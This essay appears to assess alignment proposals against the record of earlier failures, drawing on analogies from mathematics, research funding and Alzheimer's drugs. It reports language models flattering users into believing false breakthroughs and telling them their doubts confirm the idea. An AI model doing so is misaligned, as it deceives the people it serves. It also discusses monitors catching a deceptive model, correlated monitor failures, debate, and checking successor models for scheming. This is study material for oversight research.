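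Yudkowsky himself says that the first line of defence should be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone, because people can't expect to win a contest against something much smarter than they are. The cryptographic record is therefore more relevant to some alignment proposals than to others. It applies quite directly to a monitor that has to catch a model trying to deceive it, because the model is then an attacker and the monitor has to withstand attacks its designers never imagined. It is less relevant to a training method meant to give a model good aims. There is no attacker if the method works, and it may fail for a reason that codebreakers never encounter, such as training examples that fit the wrong goal as well as the right one.

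## When a claim of novelty is a warning sign

The failure of earlier alignment proposals is evidence against a new one unless it differs from them in a way that matters. Nearly every inventor says that theirs does, including those whose proposals failed, so the claim alone tells a reader very little. If the inventor knows nothing about the earlier methods, that may be a strong reason to doubt the claim.

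Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers call their work new in 90% of successful proposals and 95% of failed ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. By Bayes' rule, a claim of novelty then lowers a proposal's chance of working from 5% to 4.7%, which is too small a change to matter.

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of successful proposals and 40% of failed ones leave out earlier work on the problem. This omission has a likelihood ratio of 1/8, so odds of 1 to 19 become 1 to 152, and the probability of success falls from 5% to about 0.7%. Discussing earlier work is much weaker evidence in a proposal's favor. Its likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, which raises the probability from 5% to only 7.7%.

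Nobody has measured these shares for alignment, but the direction of the difference seems safe to assume, because an author who doesn't know about a flaw can avoid it only by luck. The omission matters less once somebody has read the proposal closely. If the proposal removes the obstacle that defeated earlier attempts, it makes little difference whether the author had heard of them.

### What "new" can mean

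A claim of novelty deserves the most attention when the proposal has a new mechanism to address a cause of failure that someone else has already identified. For example, the 2025 fix for debate targets the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. An attempted fix from 2024 required debaters to write out their whole argument, which gave up the advantage of examining only a small part of it.

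Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules instead. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, and no longer has to find the false one. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If the prover has made an argument in which neither side can locate the error, the estimator can give every smaller claim a low probability, and the prover can't show that any particular probability is wrong.

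Under the new rules, some correct arguments also lose. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and all of them must be right. An estimator who is 99% sure of each step, independently, should give the whole argument only a 37% chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest prover only if she can find a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. If she can't, the judge rejects her correct answer, which makes debate less useful but doesn't let a false answer through.

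Even so, the main theorem in an earlier version was wrong, because the definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error. Before then, readers had good reason to take the proposal seriously, because its target and conditions were explicit, but not to accept the theorem without checking it. The corrected theorem is still about idealised debaters.

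An old idea can also come back under a new name, sometimes to good effect. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, complexity theorists were already asking in 1981 what a judge with little computing power could learn from two opponents with unlimited power. Irving, Christiano and Amodei's contribution in 2018 was to use such a contest, which they called debate, to train AI. They inherited a body of theorems, so the connection to older work counted in debate's favour.

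Renaming a method does harm when it hides the method's bad record, which is the worry about AI raters and RLHF. A simple check is to describe the procedure without its new terms and ask someone who knows the field what it reminds them of.

Finally, inventors may call a proposal new because they have never come across the old one. A newcomer might reinvent utility indifference, the idea of compensating an agent for shutting down, without having read the paper in which Soares and his colleagues set out its flaws. The new version would have the same flaws, and the newcomer wouldn't address them. The rediscovery would only add evidence that the idea is tempting, which was already accepted.

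### Ten minutes to judge a proof

Mathematicians and computer scientists have long had to decide which claimed breakthroughs to read. In January 2008 several people asked Aaronson about a paper claiming a fast method for telling whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. He hadn't read it but doubted it. Three commenters on his blog thought it looked good, but the paper contained a mistake and the author withdrew it.

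In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, Aaronson asked how anyone could decide within ten minutes whether a paper claiming a breakthrough was worth reading. He worried that he might become famous for dismissing a genius, or spend his whole life proofreading nonsense.

Some of Aaronson's signs concern presentation. He thought that at least 60% of mistaken claims of a breakthrough came from authors who didn't use TeX, the standard typesetting program for mathematics. Other authors spend pages defining basic terms or dwell on the philosophical importance of their result. The more interesting signs concern content. The method might also prove something false, or conflict with an impossibility result that the paper never mentions, or the paper might not build on any previous work. Aaronson added an eleventh sign at a reader's suggestion, that the paper never discusses the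 barriers earlier researchers met or how it gets past them.

Another sign is that the techniques seem too weak for the problem. He considers this sign the hardest to apply, but often the decisive one. He compares it to being blindfolded in Boston, driven around for twenty minutes and told that you are in Beijing. You may see Chinese signs, but you haven't crossed an ocean, so you are probably in Chinatown.

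A commenter objected that the 2002 proof that computers can quickly recognise prime numbers would have failed this test and two others. Aaronson disagreed, because he had seen a big new idea in the paper and a reason why nobody had thought of it sooner. Both already knew that the proof was right, so it is hard to say how they would have scored it beforehand. But if two informed readers can disagree about how a correct paper scores, the result depends heavily on who applies the test.

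Aaronson wrote a second list, *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, in August 2010, after Vinay Deolalikar released a long proof that P ≠ NP. Aaronson had bet $200,000 against the proof before anybody had refuted it in detail, and other researchers found fatal flaws within days. He advised readers not to judge a proof by its author's credentials, because mathematicians had made catastrophic mistakes that way. He suggested first asking why the proof doesn't also work for 2SAT, a problem that resembles the hard ones but that computers can solve quickly. If the reasoning would show that 2SAT is hard too, it must be wrong. Aaronson was fairly sure that every attempt he had seen failed this check.

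People can test an argument for an alignment method by applying it to a system that is known to have failed. Suppose an inventor reasons that raters prefer honest answers, so training on ratings will produce an honest model. The same reasoning would apply to the models that Wen and colleagues studied, which became better at convincing people without becoming more accurate. The inventor then has to say what is different about the new proposal. This test takes a few minutes and uses past failures much more precisely than counting them does.

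One of the eight signs was based on a technique's track record. Aaronson warned that people who relied on descriptive complexity, a branch of logic, had often mistaken flawed proofs for correct ones. Albert Atserias objected in the comments that this was unfair to the area, since experts can easily avoid the usual mistakes. Aaronson conceded that the sign was unfair in the same way as profiling airport passengers, but he thought it probably worked better than chance.

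### A list of 116 solutions

The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger kept a public list of papers that try to settle P versus NP. *The P-versus-NP page* (Woeginger, 2016) had 116 numbered entries when he last revised it. He noted that experts had thoroughly checked and accepted only one of the papers, which does not settle the question.

Many of the papers must be wrong, whatever their arguments, because some conclude that P equals NP and others that it doesn't. One author announced in June 2015 that they were equal and in February 2016 that they were different. Several papers appeared in journals or in proceedings from well-known publishers, so publication was not a reliable filter. The count is rough because some entries cover several papers, one covers a paper presented only as evidence, and one looks like a joke.

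Laplace's rule would give the next entry a 1 in 118 chance of being right. That is too high for a paper whose argument would also prove 2SAT hard, since 2SAT is known to be easy, and far too low for a paper that has passed a computer proof checker. The list is also a poor guide to research programmes such as Mulmuley's, whose supporters never claimed to have a finished proof.

The accepted paper shows that a failed attempt can still be valuable. In 1986 and 1987 Ted Swart of the University of Guelph claimed to solve a hard route-finding problem by turning it into a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers handle quickly. Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1988 that any symmetric linear program for such a problem, including Swart's, would have to be exponentially large. Swart's claim was precise enough to refute, and the refutation was useful beyond his own papers. When others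 on the list later offered new linear programs for finding routes, a reader could first check whether Yannakakis's theorem covered them. Few failed alignment proposals have led to a result this useful for checking later ones.

### Breakthroughs made in conversation with a language model

By 2025 language models were telling many people that they had made a scientific breakthrough. On LessWrong, an internet forum where many alignment researchers write, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (eggsyntax, 2025) describes a typical case. Someone with no published research in the area has a long conversation with a model, which helps them develop an idea and then tells them it is important. The result often combines several fields, introduces new terms, and uses words such as "recursive", "fractal" and "emergent". The model may even tell the person that their doubts are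 a sign that the idea is valid.

For people in this position, eggsyntax recommends three checks:

- Give a write-up to a different model with its memory turned off, without saying whose work it is, and decide beforehand how much its verdict will count.
- State a specific, measurable prediction, register it publicly, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
- Publish the shortest and clearest version possible, with links to the data and the model's assessment, and politely ask for feedback.

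The advice to decide beforehand exists because people who have been fooled tend to take a critical verdict back to the model that fooled them, which then explains it away. Not mentioning whose work it is helps because models flatter authors, but it isn't always enough. One reader followed the instructions with a deliberately crankish essay arguing that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it lavishly, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were more critical. By then eggsyntax had decided to stop recommending Gemini for this.

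Other commenters thought the standards were wrong. One pointed out that scientists often do good work without a hypothesis or an experiment, for instance by collecting observations or explaining existing results more simply. This commenter would rather ask whether the inventor knows the state of the art and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. In reply, eggsyntax agreed with most of this but feared that people who had been fooled would treat any exception as applying to them. This is a problem for written checklists because the people who most need them are often the worst at applying them.

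Another commenter complained that the checks ignore importance, since an idea can be correct and new but interest no one. The commenter also suggested asking a model to search for prior art instead of asking it whether an idea is new. A model will readily call an idea novel but tends not to report that a search found nothing, so an empty search is better evidence of novelty. This may be the most useful of the suggestions for alignment proposals, since a search can reveal both renamed and rediscovered ideas.

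Despite the post's title, eggsyntax didn't think that using a language model discredits an idea. In an addendum, eggsyntax wrote that people who mocked the very idea of AI in science were wrong, and that what matters is whether a claim is true.

### Filters after the real proofs

Language models first made these filters more necessary. In August 2025, Aaronson wrote in *Updates!* that the bogus P versus NP papers he used to receive every week now came every day. If the number of sound papers had stayed the same, the odds that any given paper was sound would have fallen by a factor of seven. He also reported that a Springer journal had published one such paper, "SAT requires exhaustive search", and that its editor had refused to retract it after experts complained. The experts objected mainly that the paper assumes, without justification, that any method for such problems must split them into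 smaller ones. According to a commenter, the paper also claims to prove a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. AI refuted the hypothesis itself in October 2026, so the stronger version is false too.

The number of sound papers then grew too. In August, Aaronson (2026) acknowledged in the post *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 problems. A reader who had dismissed everything written with AI would have missed all of these results.

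Signs based on presentation have lost most of their value, because a language model can typeset anyone's paper and write a competent survey of earlier work. Suppose, using invented figures, that this lowers the share of failed proposals that ignore earlier work from 40% to 10%, while the share of successful proposals that do so stays at 5%. Ignoring earlier work would then halve a proposal's odds of success, instead of dividing them by eight, and including a survey would hardly raise them.

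Another reason the sign about weak techniques has become less reliable is that AI can try enormous numbers of routes that people found too tedious or unpromising. Familiar methods may therefore be enough even where nobody has yet succeeded with them. The proofs that VP and VNP differ, for example, ended with one of the oldest techniques in the field. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have trouble passing another of Aaronson's tests, since nobody can yet explain clearly how it gets past what stopped earlier attempts.

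Warning signs based on content have held up better. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026), Fortnow told would-be provers to start with something much simpler, such as showing that SAT has no quadratic algorithm, and added that they wouldn't succeed at that either. Aaronson had given similar advice in 2010, and one of the easier results on his list follows from the November proof about VP and VNP. So it is still reasonable to ask for an easier result first, but not to assume that nobody will have one.

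In mathematics, a computer can now check whether a formal proof is correct before any person understands it. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, think this is not enough, because people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it, as they argued with Alan Perlis in 1979. They call OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts "industrial pollution" that will overwhelm limited human attention. Their argument is stronger on what mathematicians need from proofs than on whether the proofs are right, but somebody still has to choose which manuscripts to read. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, proposes a website where mathematicians would openly examine, correct and attribute AI-generated results.

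Alignment researchers have no program that can check whether a method will keep a more capable model honest. But they can ask for an easier result, such as fixing a known flaw in current models, before they consider a claim about much stronger ones.

### How unusual papers fare

People who filter out strange ideas will also lose some good ones. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) tried to measure how novel research turns out, using 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 across all sciences. (A 2016 summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research gives 773,311.) They scored each article by the pairs of journals in its reference list that no earlier article had cited together, giving more weight to pairs from distant areas of research. Only 11% of articles had any new pair. They classed articles with scores in the top 1% of their field as highly novel,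 then followed citations for 14 years.

Citation counts varied about 15% more among the highly novel articles than among comparable ordinary ones. The highly novel articles also had 40% higher odds of being among the most cited 1%. If an ordinary article has a 1% chance of this, a highly novel one has about a 1.4% chance, so nearly all highly novel articles still don't reach the top 1%.

Recognition also came late. Highly novel articles were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited in their first three years, and more likely only from the fourth year on. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to show an advantage. Both groups did best outside their own fields. The highly novel articles also appeared in journals with lower impact factors, which measure how often a journal's articles are cited. These were 18% lower than expected.

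This is good evidence against judging unusual work by its early reception, but it gives little support to an inventor who ignores the field. Wang and colleagues measured novelty from the reference list, so an article could count as novel only by citing earlier work in an unusual combination, and one that cited nothing would have scored zero. They also studied only published articles, and they measured attention, which both discoveries and famous mistakes can attract.

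For alignment, the delay matters more than the 40%. Someone who scored debate in 2021, three years after Irving and his colleagues proposed it, would have found an unusual idea with a serious known flaw and no good remedy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a remedy in 2025, and needed another revision to get the theorem right.

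## What funders do with a record of failure

Until that remedy arrived, anybody working on debate needed an employer or funder willing to pay for a flawed idea. Such a funder doesn't have to believe that the idea will work, only that the chance is worth the price. If success would be worth *V*, the project costs *C* and the probability of success is *p*, she should pay when

*p* × *V* > *C*

A proposal with a 3% chance of success deserves funding if success would be worth more than about 33 times the project's cost. For a $300,000 project, that threshold is $10 million, and a method for keeping advanced AI under control would be worth far more.

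The rule assumes that the money has no better use and that a failed project loses only money. The second assumption is doubtful in alignment. Some projects in Ngo's history of the field led mainly to better commercial products, and a funder who thinks faster AI progress is dangerous should count that as a harm too.

Relying on a proposal is a different decision. Suppose a company has built a system that could do great damage, and has only this one method to keep it safe. Deploying the system brings a benefit *B* if the method works and a harm *H* if it doesn't. The company should go ahead only if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as

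*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If the harm from deploying a method that fails would be 99 times the benefit from deploying one that works, deployment is justified only if the method has a better than 99% chance of working. If the chance is 3%, the benefit would have to be more than 32 times the harm. So one person can fund research on a method and refuse to deploy anything that depends on it, without changing her mind about its chances.

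People who argue from the record often confuse whether to fund a proposal with whether to rely on it. They show that a proposal will probably fail and treat this as a reason not to fund it, although a 97% chance of failure can be acceptable in research. It is equally mistaken to feel safer because capable people have a grant to work on the problem.

### Proposals that fail together

Suppose a funder can back twenty proposals, each with a 3% chance of working. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 46%. But suppose they all depend on people being able to judge an AI system's answers well enough, and there is only a 15% chance that people can. If people can, each proposal has a 20% chance of working, and otherwise none will work. Each proposal still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 15%.

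| The twenty proposals | Chance that each works | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| All rest on the same assumption | 3% | 15% |
| Four groups of five, each with its own assumption | 3% | 35% |
| Independent | 3% | 46% |

The expected number of successes is 0.6 in every row. Variety helps because the first working method is worth far more than the second. If alignment is more like boiler safety, where every precaution helps a little, variety matters less.

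A funder who ranks proposals only by their individual chances of success can therefore choose badly. After she has funded five proposals that share the assumption, a sixth that shares it raises the chance of at least one success by about one percentage point. A proposal that doesn't need the assumption raises that chance by 1.8 points, even if its own chance of success is only 2%. A record of failures is most useful to her for learning which proposals failed for the same reason.

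Economists often say that funders can take more risk than scientists can. The usual reason, given by Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, is that a funder holds many projects whose chances of success are largely independent. A funder whose projects all depend on one assumption loses much of this advantage. A company that relies on several safeguards has the same problem if they share a weakness. Three monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will together miss 0.1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same actions.

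### How reviewers respond to novelty and bad news

Most funders ask experts to score proposals and do little of this arithmetic. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a grant competition at an American medical school. They hid everyone's names and gave each of 142 researchers 15 proposals chosen at random from 150, for a total of 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs.

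Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. The gap between the nearest and the most distant reviewers was about one point on a ten-point scale. Reviewers were assigned at random, so their expertise must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more faults. When the team ranked the proposals using only the closest experts' scores, the average proposal moved about 32 places.

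Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Scores rose with novelty at first but were much lower for the most novel fifth. A straight-line estimate puts the most novel proposal 2.7 points below the least novel one. This result is weaker, since nobody can assign novelty at random, and it comes from only 689 of the pairings. The team didn't follow up the proposals, so they couldn't rule out that very novel projects have worse prospects on average.

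If alignment reviewers behave similarly, those who know the earlier failures best will judge a new proposal most harshly, even when it is no worse than the others. A funder can partly correct for this by asking each reviewer to rank several proposals, because a harsh reviewer's first choice is still informative.

Reviewers also influence one another. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2021), Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues had 369 reviewers score 97 projects in two competitions, then showed most of them invented scores attributed to other reviewers. On scales of eight or nine points, reviewers who saw scores lower than their own cut theirs by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher ones raised theirs by only 0.45, both compared with reviewers who saw scores close to their own.

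This gap is less certain than it looks. Only reviewers who had started with middling scores could have been shown either lower or higher ones, and among them the simplest comparison gives a cut of 0.63 after seeing lower scores and a rise of 0.56 after seeing higher ones. Adjusting for their original scores widens the gap to 0.66 against 0.50. But the written comments support the idea that bad news makes people look for problems. In the second competition, 85% of the comments from reviewers who had seen lower scores discussed the merits of the proposal, mostly its weaknesses, compared with 74% from those who had seen higher scores.

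Learning that ten similar proposals have failed probably affects reviewers in much the same way. Unlike the invented scores, the record is real information, but reviewers may count it twice, first by lowering their estimate and then by searching harder for faults. The funder could address this by having reviewers assess the proposal before they see the record, then combining the two itself.

Azoulay and Greenblatt looked for evidence that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, penalizes risk when it renews grants. They studied 103,164 grant cycles from 1980 to 2015 and measured risk in four ways, such as how far scientists had moved from their earlier work. Renewal rates were 4 to 11 percentage points lower for the riskiest tenth of grants than for the least risky tenth. Novel grants, however, were renewed more often, which suggests that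 novelty and risk are different. All four measures use the results of the earlier grant, so some of the penalty may be a reasonable response to work that had gone badly.

### Whether review scores predict results

The strong form of the track-record argument assumes that people can't judge a proposal's chances well by reading it. Nobody has tested this for alignment, but it has been tested in medicine. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of more than 130,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008, in which a reviewers' score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for applicants' earlier publications, experience and institutions, so the scores reflected more than applicants' reputations.

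Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, because NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. If you take one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the scores identify the more cited one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggest having reviewers pick out the best fifth of applications and then using a lottery to choose among them.

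The two analyses' results differ less than their conclusions. In Fang's figures, a score one percentile point worse went with about ten fewer citations on average. Over 19 points, the difference is about 180 citations, which is more than the group's median of 128 per grant. So the scores are nearly useless for predicting how a single grant will do, but choosing grants by score might noticeably raise the average across several thousand. Some of the 180 may come from the few very best scores or from changes in citation habits over the years.

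Alignment funders make dozens of grants, not thousands, so they should expect little from fine distinctions between good proposals. They still have reason to read proposals, because reviewers can usually tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones, and both analyses cover only grants that had already passed this screening.

NIH itself has lost some confidence in precise scores. Its August 2026 *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* called them "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability" and proposed reporting three broad categories instead. The change would also give officials more freedom to follow the agency's priorities, so statistical concerns aren't the only motive.

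*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* looked at 227 funded applications and found that those with better average scores earned more citations, but disagreement among reviewers made no difference. This is only one small study, but a funder who prefers controversial alignment proposals, on the theory that a brilliant idea will have both admirers and enemies, has little evidence for doing so.

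### The amyloid drugs

Alzheimer's researchers have argued for years over whether a run of failures was a reason to abandon an approach. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that the disease starts when amyloid beta, a fragment of a protein, builds up in the brain. The genetic evidence for this was good. People in some families inherit mutations that affect amyloid production and develop Alzheimer's in middle age. Companies therefore tried to stop the brain from making amyloid or to clear it away.

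The early attempts went badly. In 2002 the drug company Elan stopped giving patients an experimental vaccine after about 6% of them developed brain inflammation. In 2010 Eli Lilly abandoned semagacestat, which blocked an enzyme that helps make amyloid, because patients taking it got worse faster than those on a placebo. Later, companies put most of their hopes in antibodies that attach to amyloid.

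| Antibody | Main results | Effect on amyloid plaques | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bapineuzumab | 2012 | Small | Failed |
| Solanezumab | 2012, 2016 | Almost none | Failed |
| Crenezumab | 2019 | Small | Stopped early |
| Aducanumab | 2019 | Large | One trial succeeded, one failed |
| Gantenerumab | 2022 | Large, but less than hoped | Failed |
| Lecanemab | 2022 | Large | Slowed decline |
| Donanemab | 2023 | Large | Slowed decline |

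By 2019 critics had a strong case for giving up on amyloid. Researchers who followed patients from the vaccine trial had found that some died with severe dementia even though their plaques were almost gone. Many old people have plaques and no dementia at all. Defenders seemed to have a new excuse for every failure, such as that the patients were too ill or the dose too low. The journalist Sharon Begley reported that scientists with other theories had struggled to get grants and publish. That last complaint is about how the field divided its support among theories, and it could be justified even if amyloid does cause the disease.

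Some of the excuses were testable, and the evidence supported them. Doctors had chosen patients for the early trials by their symptoms, and later brain scans showed that a sizeable minority had no amyloid plaques to remove. Several of the drugs had also removed very little amyloid. These trials were poor tests of whether clearing amyloid helps, much as the computers of 1970 were a poor test of neural networks.

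In June 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved aducanumab because it cleared plaques, against the advice of nearly all the agency's outside advisers. Biogen, its maker, discontinued it in 2024. Lecanemab had a better trial, which followed 1,795 patients for 18 months. Those who took the drug got worse by an average of 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, compared with 1.66 for those who took a placebo, so the drug slowed decline by 27%. The FDA gave it full approval in 2023 and approved donanemab a year later.

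Debate then turned to how much the drugs help. In April 2026 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 17 trials with 20,342 patients in *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*. It judged the average effect on memory and thinking after 18 months to be trivial, at about a tenth of a standard deviation. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen treated patient would do better than a randomly chosen untreated one about 53% of the time. Brain swelling occurred in 119 of every 1,000 treated patients and 12 of every 1,000 untreated patients. The reviewers recommended that future research on drugs to slow the disease focus on other mechanisms.

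Critics objected to the review's reference class. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026), 12 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had missed their main goals, three tested aducanumab, and only two tested drugs that doctors now use. Bart De Strooper of University College London said that averaging successes with failures was bound to make the successes look weaker. Hardy went further in a statement published by UK DRI, Britain's dementia research institute: "Successful therapies remove amyloid from the brain, and unsuccessful ones do not."

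De Strooper's arithmetic is right, and the two successes were probably not luck. If none of the drugs had any effect, there would be a less than 2% chance that even one of 17 trials would reach the level of statistical significance that both of these did. Hardy's rule is too simple, though, because gantenerumab removed a great deal of amyloid and still failed, as did aducanumab in one of its two trials. Some patients may also have realized from the swelling that they were getting the real drug, which could have made the benefit look larger.

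The benefit of the two approved drugs is also small when they are considered separately. Robert Howard, also of University College London, told reporters that the benefits in individual trials were about 2% of the range of the tests. Lecanemab's benefit was 0.45 points out of 18, or 2.5%. *Morbus Alzheimer* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, November 2026) reported that lecanemab's effect may last five years, but the trial's organisers had offered the drug to the placebo group after 18 months, so the long-term comparison is less reliable.

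A pessimist who said in 2012 that the next amyloid drug would probably fail was right for most of the following decade. Someone who said that no amyloid drug could ever slow the disease appears to have been wrong. Anyone who doubted the original hope of a drug that stops Alzheimer's has been right so far. Optimists can point out that researchers learned why several early drugs had failed, fixed those faults and got a different result. But the effect was much smaller than the theory had led people to expect, which suggests that something besides amyloid keeps the disease going.

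Funding the trial and relying on the drug were also separate decisions. Paying for the lecanemab trial in 2019 was reasonable, even though a health service can reasonably hesitate over the drug now. Gesund.at's *Zweifel an Zusatznutzen für Alzheimer-Antikörper Lecanemab* (2025) reports that Germany's institute for assessing treatments found no added benefit from it. Medical Brief notes that the body that advises Britain's health service was reconsidering both approved drugs after their makers won appeals.

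Cochrane's advice to study other mechanisms makes sense for a portfolio that had relied heavily on one theory, whether or not the approved drugs help. But a negative verdict on a whole class of approaches can also discourage research outside that class. The Alzheimer's Society, a British charity, says people have already asked it whether joining a trial is still worthwhile, and some of those trials test drugs unrelated to amyloid. Similarly, funders took ALPAC's report on machine translation as a reason to cut basic research as well.

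### Funders and MIRI

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He advised against giving money to the institute, which renamed itself MIRI the following year. One of his technical objections was that it had neglected the option of building AI as a tool that answers questions, like a route planner, instead of an agent that acts. That alternative looks weaker now that companies sell agents.

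Karnofsky also objected that the institute had few impressive endorsements and had passed up chances to test its abilities on work that outsiders could judge. The usual track-record argument is based on failed proposals, but he treated the lack of checkable attempts as a bad sign in itself. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director at the time, conceded much of the criticism of how it had been run.

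Karnofsky also rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe justifies a donation. This is the funding rule from the start of this section with an enormous *V*, and it would justify almost any alignment proposal, including hopeless ones. A year earlier he had argued that funders should shrink an estimate of a project's value towards what is normal for its class, and shrink it more if the estimate is rough. If both the class and the errors follow bell curves,

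adjusted value = *m* + (*e* − *m*) × *s*² / (*s*² + *r*²)

where *m* is the average for the class, *s* its spread, *e* the estimate for this project and *r* the typical error in such estimates. Suppose that projects in a class return $1 of benefit per dollar on average, with a spread of $1, and an enthusiast estimates $100 for a new one. If the typical error is $5, the adjusted value is about $4.80. If it is $100, the adjusted value is $1.01, and the enthusiast's claim has made almost no difference.

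The formula's weak point is its use of a bell curve. A few research projects turn out to be worth thousands of times the average, which would be practically impossible under a bell curve. With a more realistic curve, a large estimate would count for more. Still, the formula explains why a funder may reject a proposal whose promised value is 1,000 times its cost because she doesn't believe the estimate.

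Karnofsky later took the risks of AI much more seriously, and helped lead Open Philanthropy, a large funder that grew out of GiveWell. In 2016 it asked its technical advisers and outside academics to review MIRI's recent papers. The reviewers were not impressed, and Open Philanthropy's summary compared all the work reviewed to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's research agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other work it could fund.

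It gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, partly because it doubted its own judgement. So few people outside MIRI had worked on these problems that independent experts were hard to find. It also thought MIRI might attract talented people to the field and add to the variety of approaches. Both are sound reasons to fund work you expect to fail, and the second is portfolio reasoning.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine-learning researcher had very favourably reviewed its paper on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. In 2020 Open Philanthropy added about $7.7 million over two years, and at the end of that year MIRI largely gave up on its newer, mostly private research. Most long shots fail, so this doesn't show that the grants were mistakes. But research grants are partly meant to produce knowledge that others can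 use, and other funders learned little from this failure.

### Stalled approaches in 2025 and 2026

Recent funders have mostly avoided judging whole programmes. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. Most of the areas involved experiments on existing models. One area, estimating how often a model will misbehave in rare cases, continued work that ARC had taken up after its contest on eliciting latent knowledge. Another was "new moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, so the funder was openly looking for ideas that would probably fail.

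The UK AI Security Institute launched its £15 million Alignment Project in July 2025. It divides alignment into smaller questions for specialists in fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. This helps research on debate, because a complexity theorist can repair one of its theorems without believing that debate will ever control a superintelligence. The risk is that specialists solve the pieces that suit their field and nobody checks whether the pieces fit together, which is similar to Wentworth's complaint about streetlights.

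Donors can still back people who have given up on a research programme. MIRI, for example, now seeks funding for different work. In December 2025 it began its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million, mainly to pay for policy research and public communication. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, promised to match the first $1.6 million.

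If an approach stalled before anyone established whether it works, a funder can often pay for a small test first, which can be well worth the money even when the approach's record is bad enough to rule out funding a full attempt. Suppose a full attempt to revive iterated amplification would cost $1 million, has a 3% chance of success and would be worth $25 million if it worked. The expected return is $750,000, which is less than the cost, so the funder should turn it down. But suppose 80% of sound approaches and 20% of unsound ones would pass a $50,000 trial with current models. She would then pay for the full attempt only after a pass. The chance of a pass is 22%, and it would raise the probability of success to 11%. On average she would spend $268,000 for an expected return of $600,000.

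## A worked case: having AI systems do alignment research

AI systems can now run small trials of this kind largely by themselves. Many people at AI companies want AI systems to do most of the research needed to align their successors. This is a leading alignment proposal, and it is a good test case for the track-record argument because it has a history, recent experimental results, and a critic who says it repeats an old mistake.

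*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version of the plan. A company starts with a model that it has good reason to believe isn't scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own). Copies of this model work with people to find ways of aligning the next model, and then estimate the probability that the next model isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the new model, which joins the research on the one after it. People hand over more of the work each time. The plan depends on each model being only slightly more capable than the last, so that aligning it is within its predecessor's ability.

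### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, explains that the team meant to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), training AI systems to do alignment research was already one of the three pillars of Leike's work at OpenAI. The company added a deadline and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far.

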